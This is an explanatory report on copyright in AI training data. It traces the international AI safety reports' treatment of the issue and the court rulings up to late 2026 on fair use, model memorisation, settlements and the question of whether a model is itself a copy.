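# Copyright and AI training data: the risk described in the 2024 interim international AI safety report, and the law up to 2026

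## What the 2024 report said about copyright

Copyright gives authors, artists and other creators control over the copying of their work. Britain's Statute of Anne gave this control to book authors in 1710, and later laws extended it to music, photographs, films, broadcasts and computer code. Developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots and image generators, now train their models on billions of these works. They take much of this material from the internet, often without a licence. Many writers, musicians and publishers consider this infringement, while many developers say existing law permits it.

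The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, includes about two pages on copyright. It lists copyright last among six "systemic" risks from AI, after labour markets, the global AI divide, market concentration, the environment and privacy. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The report drew on 75 experts, including a panel that 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated. It summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

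### The claims in the copyright section

Bengio and the other experts attributed much of the recent progress in AI to the mass collection of web data, which often includes protected works. They argued that this strains the arrangements by which creators consent to the use of their work, get paid for it and control how it is used. A novelist normally secures all three through a contract with a publisher, but a program that collects millions of web pages offers no contract. The experts added that some artists also want protection for their style, voice or likeness, which copyright does not give them.

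The experts also expected the use of protected works at scale to change the incentives to create. A creator who cannot control how others use a work may have less reason to make the next one. This prediction is reasonable given the purpose of copyright, but in 2024 the evidence for it was thin. The section's summary calls a change in incentives "likely", while the text below it states only that loss of control "may" discourage creative expression, and cites no study for that sentence.

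Bengio and colleagues' claim most relevant to AI safety is that unclear copyright law partly explains why major developers often do not disclose their training data. Outside researchers can judge a model's risks better if they know what it was trained on, but a developer that publishes a list of its training data also gives potential claimants their evidence. The executive summary presents this effect as a fact, while the claim in the section itself is only that fear of lawsuits "may" discourage disclosure. The cited source is a comment that the researcher Robert Mahari and colleagues sent to the US Copyright Office in 2023. The mechanism is plausible, but companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and the section contains nothing that would separate the two motives.

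Developers who wanted to use only lawful data would also have found it difficult. The experts reported that about 60% of popular datasets in the most widely used open repositories had missing or incorrect licence information, so developers could not rely on a label that permitted reuse. Tools for finding copyright-free material within web data were also limited. New standards for documenting datasets and for letting creators signal consent were still in development.

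According to the section's only sentence on model outputs, technical measures can reduce the risk that an output infringes copyright, but the risk is hard to eliminate.

The experts left open whether training is lawful. They noted that in the United States, scholars had defended it as fair use and litigants had challenged it. They also listed several complications: whether someone had assembled a dataset for machine learning or for another purpose, whether the legal test applies to a model's inputs or its outputs, which country's law governs, and who is liable. The experts assumed readers already knew most of the basic law behind these questions.

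### What copyright protects, and where

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts, ideas, methods or an artist's general style. The *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the example of a news article. Another journalist may report the same facts but may not copy the first journalist's choice of words. This distinction appears in copyright laws around the world, and much of the argument about AI depends on it. Developers describe training as extracting patterns and relationships, which nobody owns. Their opponents answer that a model can also take in the expression itself.

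A copyright owner has exclusive rights, chiefly to copy the work, distribute copies, adapt it, perform it, and communicate it to the public, which includes putting it online. Anyone else needs permission, usually a licence, unless the law makes an exception. The most important of these rights for AI is the right of reproduction, which covers copying the work, or a substantial part of it, in any form. DSIT gives the example of a drawing of a cartoon mouse. Ears, whiskers and a tail are generic, but the particular shape the artist gave them is expression, and a heavily compressed file that keeps that shape is still a copy. Whether the even more abstract representations that developers use in training keep such expression is debated.

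Several rights may also cover one item. A pop song contains a composition and a lyric, perhaps by different people, and the recording and the performance carry separate rights. A developer who wants a licence for the song may have to deal with all the owners.

There is no worldwide copyright law. Treaties such as the Berne Convention set minimum standards, so most countries protect similar works against similar uses, but each country writes its own exceptions. Under the treaties' "three-step test", an exception must cover only special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The law of the country where an act takes place generally governs it, so if a British novelist's book is copied into a dataset in California, American law applies to that copying.

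### Exceptions that may cover AI training

In the United States the exception that matters is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. It contains no rule about AI. A court decides each case by weighing four statutory factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from that of the original.
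2. The nature of the work. Copying from a novel is harder to justify than copying from a technical manual, because the novel is more creative.
3. The amount of the work that the user takes, and how substantial that portion is in relation to the whole.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work or on its value, including whether the new use would substitute for the original.

The factors can favour different sides. The third weighs against a developer who copies an entire novel for training, but the developer may argue under the first that teaching a model the patterns of language is a different purpose from giving a reader a story. Nobody can be certain of the result until a court rules, and this is a large part of the uncertainty that Bengio and colleagues described.

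The European Union wrote its exceptions into a statute, Directive 2019/790. The text and data mining exception, in Article 4, allows anyone to copy works for automated analysis, including for commercial purposes, if they have lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. Legislators agreed the directive before chatbots became popular, and DSIT notes that later interpretation has extended the exceptions to AI training.

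The interim report mentions the European exception only in passing and omits the opt-out, which lets European copyright owners object to the use of their work in training. It cites a 2018 study of the directive, which was then still a proposal. A reader who relied on this section alone could conclude that Europe permits training without restriction.

Bengio and colleagues named three other countries as places where such use may be lawful. DSIT sets out what their rules require:

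- Japan allows uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or sentiments a work expresses, provided that they do not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests.
- Singapore allows computational data analysis, including the training of machine learning systems and including commercial use, for anyone who has lawful access to the work.
- Israel has a fair use defence of its own, and its Ministry of Justice published an opinion in 2022 on the use of protected material for machine learning.

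The UK has nothing as broad. Its data mining exception covers only non-commercial research.

### Acquiring a novel, training on it, and producing text from it

Training and using an AI model can involve copying a work at several stages, each of which can raise a separate copyright question. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a novel. The developer must first acquire a copy by buying one, licensing one, collecting one from a website or downloading one from a pirate library, an online collection of books copied without permission. To train the model, the developer cleans the text, breaks it into short units and turns these into numbers, making further copies in the process, and then adjusts the model's internal values, called weights, so that it learns to predict the text. If the model later responds to a user's request with a passage that reproduces a substantial part of the novel,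 that passage is a new copy and possibly a new infringement.

Whether one of these acts is lawful does not settle whether the others are. A company in London might lawfully buy the e-book and then train a commercial chatbot on it. The purchase lets the company read the book but not make further copies, so training without a licence probably infringes copyright. In the European Union, the same training could be lawful until the publisher opts out.

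Conversely, Singapore's exception covers infringing copies if the user did not know they were infringing. A developer there might train on a dataset without knowing that it contains a pirated copy of the novel. The training could be lawful even though whoever copied the novel into the dataset infringed copyright.

Whether a model's output infringes copyright is a separate question from whether its training was lawful. In Japan, a developer might train on the novel within the terms of the exception, but official guidance there, as DSIT summarises it, does not extend the exception to generating material similar to protected works. If the chatbot then prints the first chapter, the developer cannot rely on the lawfulness of the training as a defence. Conversely, if a developer had no right to train on the novel, its model may still tell a user which city the story is set in without that answer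 infringing copyright, because it takes a fact and none of the author's expression.

Repeated training and memorisation complicate this in practice. Several companies may train the same model in turn. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* gives the example of Llama 3, whose weights Meta released to the public and which Perplexity and Nvidia then trained further to make their own models. The question of whether "the training" was lawful then covers several acts by several parties, perhaps in several countries. A model has memorised training material if it retains the material in a form from which passages or images can be reproduced. If a model has memorised a work, the model itself might count as a copy, and giving it to someone else might count as distribution. Developers and rightholders gave the U.S. Copyright Office sharply different accounts of how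 much models memorise.

### The later editions

Bengio's full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, has a longer copyright section of about five pages. It adds definitions of copyright and fair use, and distinguishes more clearly than the interim report between legal questions about collecting data, using it, and producing outputs that resemble protected works. It also adds a passage on memorisation, with the *Harry Potter* books as the example, and warns that methods for removing learned material from a model often leave some of it behind.

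The main new finding was that rightholders were acting before the courts had ruled. Since May 2024, more websites had put up barriers against crawlers, the automated programs AI developers use to collect web pages. Bengio and colleagues worried that these barriers would also affect web archives, academic researchers and accessibility tools, which depend on crawlers too. Large AI companies could pay for licences or build better crawlers, but smaller organisations often could do neither. The experts thought these difficulties might outlast the lawsuits.

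The claim about disclosure also became stronger. The interim section said that fear of legal risk "may" deter developers from disclosing their data. The 2025 section drops the "may", and its summary adds that the resulting secrecy makes independent safety research harder. This made copyright more clearly relevant to a safety report, since the harm described now extended beyond creators to anyone trying to examine a model.

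A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had no copyright section and kept only two systemic risks: labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote that the new edition is narrower than its predecessor, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, because the organisers decided after consultation to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They did not report that the copyright problem had been solved or that the earlier claims were wrong.

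They left broader concerns to other bodies and named the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. That panel has not so far treated copyright as a separate topic. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), published in July, has no heading for copyright in the table of contents and no mention of it in the executive summary. In a passage about factual accuracy, the panel says that the way language models learn enables "novel outputs, rather than copying", which would be one of the points in dispute in a copyright case. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

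## Whether training on protected works is lawful in the United States

When Bengio and colleagues left this question open in May 2024, no American court had decided whether AI training is fair use. Three decisions since then partly answer the question, but they do not agree. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, could train on books without a licence but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), but warned that training without permission would be illegal in most cases. In September 2026 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that Ross Intelligence, a legal search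 company, had not made fair use of a competitor's material.

### The argument for fair use and the objections to it

A developer that relies on fair use has to prove it, but does not have to win on every factor. Developers argue that training uses works for a new purpose, that it requires copying whole works, and that the model's output does not replace the originals.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, supported the claim about purpose in a court brief, calling training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Both California judges agreed that training is transformative. The objection is that developers analyse books to produce more writing. Alsup himself found that Anthropic valued books like the plaintiffs' for their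 creative expression, because customers wanted Claude to write as compellingly as those authors did. That finding makes it harder to describe training as extracting facts and patterns that nobody owns.

A model learns more from a complete book than from extracts. One of Meta's expert witnesses described books as "long but consistent", which makes them useful for teaching a model to handle long texts. Alsup accepted that Anthropic needed to copy as much as it did to train its models, according to IPWatchdog (2025). He also found that the company could have trained them without these books, or any books, if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and computing power. A developer that trains on a novel has to copy all of it, but this does not mean that the developer had to use that novel or should get it free. Chhabria wrote that if protected works are as necessary as the companies say,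 the companies will find a way to pay for them.

According to *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025), Alsup found that training does not displace demand for the originals. Someone who wants to read one of Andrea Bartz's thrillers, for example, still has to get a copy, because Claude does not supply the text. Opponents reply that a model can take an author's customers by producing large numbers of competing thrillers at almost no cost, even if it copies none of the author's sentences. The two California judges disagree mainly about this theory of harm, which is called market dilution.

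### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022, including at least five million from Library Genesis, and it knew that they were pirated. In 2024 it began to buy millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company kept all the books in a permanent central library, and its engineers chose sets of them for training. Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024.

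Anthropic argued that all this copying served one purpose, training. Alsup instead separated the uses and judged each of them:

- Training on the books was fair use, and he called it "exceedingly transformative".
- Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic only replaced its paper copies with digital ones. It did not add to the number of copies or pass any on.
- Keeping pirated books in the central library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept them even after deciding that it would not train on them, so training could not be the excuse.

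In his ruling on training, Alsup assumed the authors' claim that the models had memorised books almost word for word was true. He still found for Anthropic, because software filtered the model's output before it reached users and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy. A developer whose chatbot prints long passages from books could not rely on the decision in the same way.

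*Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI lawsuits, reproduces a passage in which Alsup wrote that pirating a book that is otherwise available is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer immediately uses it for training and then discards it. He added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, so *Bartz* does not settle whether a developer may download a pirated book, train on it and delete it.

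### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

Thirteen authors, most of them well-known novelists, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. They argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Judge Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". He found that Llama could not reproduce enough of their text to matter, and held that authors have no right to the market for training licences.

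Chhabria thought a different argument might have won. If a company trained a model on biographies and the model could then produce endless new ones, Robert Caro's famous *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, but less well-known books about Lyndon Johnson might lose theirs, and fewer people would then write biographies. Romance and spy novels could lose readers in the same way. Chhabria worried most about new writers, and Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge* quotes his fear that a flood of generated books could stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

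But the thirteen authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it. Mondaq's *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* explains that they needed to win decisively on market harm because Meta's use was highly transformative. Chhabria gave Meta summary judgment, a decision without a trial. He stressed that the ruling affected only these thirteen people and did not make Meta's training lawful in general. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) classes his remarks about dilution as dicta, comments not needed to decide the case, so other judges can adopt them but do not have to.

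Alsup had already rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which may also lead to many competing books, and said that copyright law is not concerned with that kind of competition. Chhabria replied that the comparison fails because teaching children to write is unlike making a product that one person can use to generate countless books. He also accused Alsup of brushing aside the most important factor, the effect on the market.

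Chhabria is right about the difference in scale, but scale alone does not answer Alsup's legal point. Copyright protects an author against copying, and a new spy novel that takes nothing from an older one ordinarily just competes with it. Causation is also a problem, because if a model trained on other people's spy novels would have flooded the market just as effectively, copying one novelist's books did that novelist little extra harm. A plaintiff who relies on dilution will need evidence about sales in a particular market and about what training on particular books contributed. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* gave Chhabria no evidence on either point.

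The judges also differed on piracy, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria ruled for Meta on training even though Meta had also taken its copies from pirate libraries. Anthropic's decision to keep its copies indefinitely explains part of the difference. Developers still cannot safely conclude from *Kadrey* that the source of their books is irrelevant.

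### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. The case had become a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, and the potential damages were very large. In September 2025 Alsup gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement. It covers about 482,000 books, far fewer than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded, and pays about $3,100 per book before legal fees.

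US law allows copyright owners to claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums per work that do not depend on proof of loss. These normally run from $750 to $30,000, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Multiplying by 482,000 books gives the range that Anthropic faced:

| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750 (usual minimum) | about $361 million |
| $3,100 (the settlement) | about $1.5 billion |
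| $30,000 (usual maximum) | about $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | about $72 billion |

The settlement is therefore about four times the usual minimum and about 2% of the highest possible award. Anthropic faced a real risk of higher awards because Alsup had found that it knew the books were pirated. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Judge Approves Anthropic’s $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), puts the potential damages higher, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Reaching that total at the maximum rate would require well over a million books, so the estimate cannot refer only to the books in the settlement.

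Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval to the settlement on 20 July 2026. By then authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some authors objected that the sum was too small, but Martínez-Olguín said they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. She awarded the lawyers about $101 million in fees, down from the $187.5 million they had requested. Other authors and publishers left the class and are suing Anthropic separately.

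Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion because of how it had acquired and kept the books. News reports often describe the money as payment for training on them, but Alsup had already held that the training was lawful. The settlement sets no precedent, because it is an agreement between the parties, and a judge who approves one decides whether it is fair to the class members, not whether the defendant broke the law. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and Chhabria had criticised Alsup's within two days. Anthropic's deputy general counsel therefore overstated the effect of the fair use ruling by saying, after the settlement was approved, that it "remains the law today".

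### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

In February 2025 a trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled that Ross had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright by copying headnotes to make training data for a legal search engine, and that this was not fair use. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion, written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Anyone may copy the opinions themselves, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. Ross's search engine, a rival to Westlaw, answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million opinions. To train it, Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based many of the questions on headnotes. Bibas compared the texts and found that any reasonable juror would have to find that the contractors had copied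 2,243 of the headnotes.

The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026, in the first American appeal to decide whether AI training was fair use. Ross mainly argued that its customers saw only passages from public opinions, never the headnotes. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the judges considered the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw used the headnotes to help lawyers find the relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. They contrasted this with Google Books, for which Google scanned whole libraries to make a search tool that could lead readers to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted its customers to stop using Westlaw.

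Ross's argument that it needed to copy the headnotes also failed. It could have written its training questions from the free opinions, but it used headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Law360 reported that Ross had told the court it used only about 25,000 of 28 million headnotes, but the judges treated each headnote as a complete work. The nature of the headnotes, which are largely factual, slightly favoured Ross. The effect on the market did not favour Ross, because it had advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices and some law firms had switched.

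Opinions differ on how much this matters for chatbots. On the narrow reading, it matters little because Ross's system generated no text, its product competed directly with the source of its training data, and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Bibas had also said that only non-generative AI was before him. Brinsa accepts these limits and says it is a mistake to read the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT.

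The wider reading focuses on the court's method. The judges asked what the finished product was for, not whether training is a different activity from reading, and a court could ask a chatbot's developer the same question. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes this view for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. According to a Third Circuit (2026) transcript, Ross's own lawyer told the judges much the same, warning that the trial ruling called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution". Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had criticised Bibas for not explaining why generative AI should be different.

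The narrow reading describes the court's decision better, but the wider one identifies a weakness in the developers' argument. Ross lost even though its product showed customers none of Thomson Reuters' text. Training is therefore not fair use merely because the output copies nothing, at least where the product does the same job as the work it was trained on. This is a greater risk for the developer of a chatbot that answers questions about the news than for the developer of a coding assistant trained on some novels. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in California and New York, where the largest developers face most of their lawsuits, need not follow it.

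Some critics think the case should have ended before the court reached fair use. The nonprofit Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. A headnote that states a rule of law in one sentence may be an example. If the critics are right, the decision's flaw is specific to headnotes and would not help a developer that trained on novels.

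### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The next major decision will probably come from New York. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that they had used millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT and other products. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, had sued OpenAI over books three months earlier. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

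The combined case is far larger than *Bartz*. The news publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works. If Stein found infringement, counted each as a separate work and awarded the usual minimum of $750 for each, damages would total $8.1 billion.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. Microsoft made this argument about both books and news articles in its motion, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The publishers answer that the companies copied without a licence and built products that compete with the originals. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports their complaint that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles.

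The US Department of Justice supported the defence, telling Stein that training on protected texts should not expose developers to broad liability for infringement, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Its statement does not bind a judge. Ross cited the same statement to the Third Circuit. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports, and Ross lost a few weeks later.

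On 6 November Stein also accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The News/Media Alliance, the Writers Guilds, the filmmaker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz backed the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the investment firm Khosla Ventures backed the companies. OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive filings, including the government's, and mentioned none from the other side. The Copyright Alliance, which filed for the plaintiffs, counted 52 briefs and reported that most favoured copyright owners (Harfield, 2026, *Majority of 'In Re*). The briefs show that many industries have a stake in the result, but the number on each side is poor evidence of who is right.

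The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It told Stein that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. If Stein accepted both points, OpenAI would win on training but still face liability for its answers.

Stein must also follow the appeals court for New York, which approved Google Books in 2015. That decision helps OpenAI defend its copying of whole works, but Google's tool gave readers information about books, while the publishers say that ChatGPT competes with their journalism. The effect on the market may therefore matter more in this case than it did in California. Rijo reported that several briefs for OpenAI argue directly against market dilution. Stein had not ruled by 11 November 2026 and could rule for either side, but if the facts about market harm are in dispute,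 a jury will have to settle them first.

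## When a model or its answers reproduce a work

A ruling that training is lawful would not settle whether the trained model or its answers are copies. An answer may reproduce a work that the model memorised, or one found through retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches a web page to answer the user's question. *The New York Times* included near-verbatim copies of articles produced in both ways in its complaint.

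What a developer can do about copied text depends on where the text came from. A company can quickly stop its chatbot from fetching a newspaper's pages, but removing a memorised novel from a model's weights is much harder.

### How models memorise text, and how researchers measure it

Each step of training adjusts a language model's weights slightly to make the correct next token, which is a word or part of a word, more likely. For most text this leaves only general patterns, but if the same passage appears hundreds of times in the data, each repetition pushes the weights further towards its exact wording. Famous books are especially likely to be memorised because people quote and copy them across the web. Larger models also tend to memorise more, since they have more weights to store detail. These causes do not explain every case, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues write in *Extracting memorized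 pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that the reasons are not fully understood.

The standard test gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the right words. A single attempt can mislead, because a model usually chooses among likely tokens partly at random and may continue the same passage differently next time. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated how likely the exact continuation was. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and multiplied together the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50:

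p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

This product is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would complete the passage only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand attempts, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, which gives roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A version of Meta's first Llama model had a probability of about 35% for one quotation from that novel, so it would produce the exact words about once in three attempts.

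They applied this method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the opening chapter, it reproduced the whole *Harry Potter* book almost perfectly.

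These results weaken arguments on both sides in court. Developers' claim that a model contains only statistical correlations is hard to maintain when the model can reproduce a novel. Plaintiffs describe models as giant copying machines, yet the models memorised little of most of the books. Chhabria's finding in *Kadrey* that Llama could not reproduce enough of thirteen authors' books to matter is therefore compatible with Llama's reproduction of *Harry Potter*. The variation between books also makes class actions harder, because one author's evidence of memorisation may not apply to another's book.

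The 0.1% threshold is a scientific standard, and a court may want a different one. If someone needs thousands of attempts to obtain one passage, the practical harm to its author may be small. But Cooper and colleagues argue that a memorised work may make the model a copy, even if nobody can get the text out. Such a copy might be fair use, but a developer would have to justify it separately from the copying during training. That would be harder for a company that releases its weights to the public.

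Commercial chatbots can also reproduce books, despite their safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports how much of several books researchers obtained in nearly the original wording. The results for two *Harry Potter* books differ widely:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.3% | 35.6% |
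| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 69.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

Claude reproduced about 76,000 of the first book's 82,000 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.6% of *1984* and 0.1% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

The percentages measure what researchers could obtain when they tried, not how often ordinary users receive pages of a novel. A low percentage does not prove that a model memorised little, because its safeguards may have blocked the text. The result for Claude suggests that its safeguards can fail, which the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not alleged.

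### Output filters

Developers try to prevent infringing answers in several ways. They can train a model to refuse when someone asks for the first chapter of a novel, or give it standing instructions not to quote at length. They can also compare each answer with a database of protected texts and block it if too many consecutive words match.

A filter can only catch works in its database, and no developer has a complete collection of the world's songs, articles and books. A search for matching words may also miss a close paraphrase, which can still infringe. A stricter filter may block a critic who wants to quote two lines of a poem, or a student who asks for a page of *Frankenstein*, which is out of copyright. Even if a model has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reciting a certain passage in response to a certain request, a million such requests would produce about a thousand copies before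 any filtering.

Bengio and colleagues were therefore right in 2024 that technical measures could reduce this risk but would struggle to eliminate it. But they wrote only about outputs. A filter usually runs in the software around a model, so a person who downloads the weights does not have to use it. And if the weights themselves are an unlawful copy, even a perfect filter would not remove the infringement.

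### Whether the trained model is a copy: *Getty* and *GEMA*

Courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers to this question in November 2025, a week apart.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, accused Stability of training it on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that this had happened in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim about the generated images after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which includes importing an infringing copy into the UK or distributing it there. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying photographs.

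Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a downloadable model, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she ruled against Getty because Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. In her view, training changed the weights without making them copies of the works used to train them.

Getty won a narrow point about trade marks. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with imitations of Getty's watermarks, and Smith found infringement in a small number of cases. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that Stability could not pass this liability on to its users. Getty challenged the copyright ruling in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (*Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Because Getty abandoned its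 training claim, the appeal cannot decide whether it is lawful to train a model in Britain without a licence.

GEMA, which manages rights for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had supplied the lyrics in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what they asked ChatGPT to write.

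The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It compared the answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models must have memorised the lyrics, because the matches were too long and detailed to be coincidence. EU law reserves reproduction "by any means and in any form" to the copyright owner, and the judges held that this covers lyrics stored as numerical weights, even though nobody can read them directly from the model. They also held that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because it allows copying for analysis and a model that retains whole lyrics goes beyond that. OpenAI appealed.

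The facts explain most of the difference between the rulings. The weights in Smith's case stored no photographs, whereas the Munich judges inferred from the model's answers that its weights contained nine songs. Cooper and colleagues call that inference uncontroversial in machine learning. Getty had no comparable proof that Stable Diffusion had memorised the photographs at issue.

The legal questions also differed. Smith had to decide whether a model that reached Britain from abroad was an "infringing copy", whereas the Munich judges had to decide whether there had been any reproduction, which EU law defines very broadly. But British law also treats electronic storage of a work as copying, so a British judge with the Munich evidence might well have agreed with the Munich court. Developers cannot safely read *Getty* as a ruling that no model is ever a copy.

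Courts elsewhere could impose severe remedies if they adopt the Munich view. Cooper and colleagues point out that American courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs and could do the same to an infringing model. Destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars over nine songs would seem disproportionate, and a judge might prefer damages or an order against further copying. But the possibility of destruction gives copyright owners a strong position in settlement talks.

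### Answers built by retrieval: *Like Company v. Google*

A chatbot can copy a news article it has not memorised. Google's Gemini, for example, can find articles online and use them to write answers, which lets it discuss events that happened after its training ended. This practice led to the first case about generative AI at the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings on EU law bind national courts.

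Like Company runs free, ad-supported Hungarian news sites. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' fears, neither of which was in the article.

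Like Company relied on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. This right does not cover "very short extracts". According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, the company argued that Gemini's answers went beyond such extracts and replaced visits to its site. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about Gemini's answers and two about its training.

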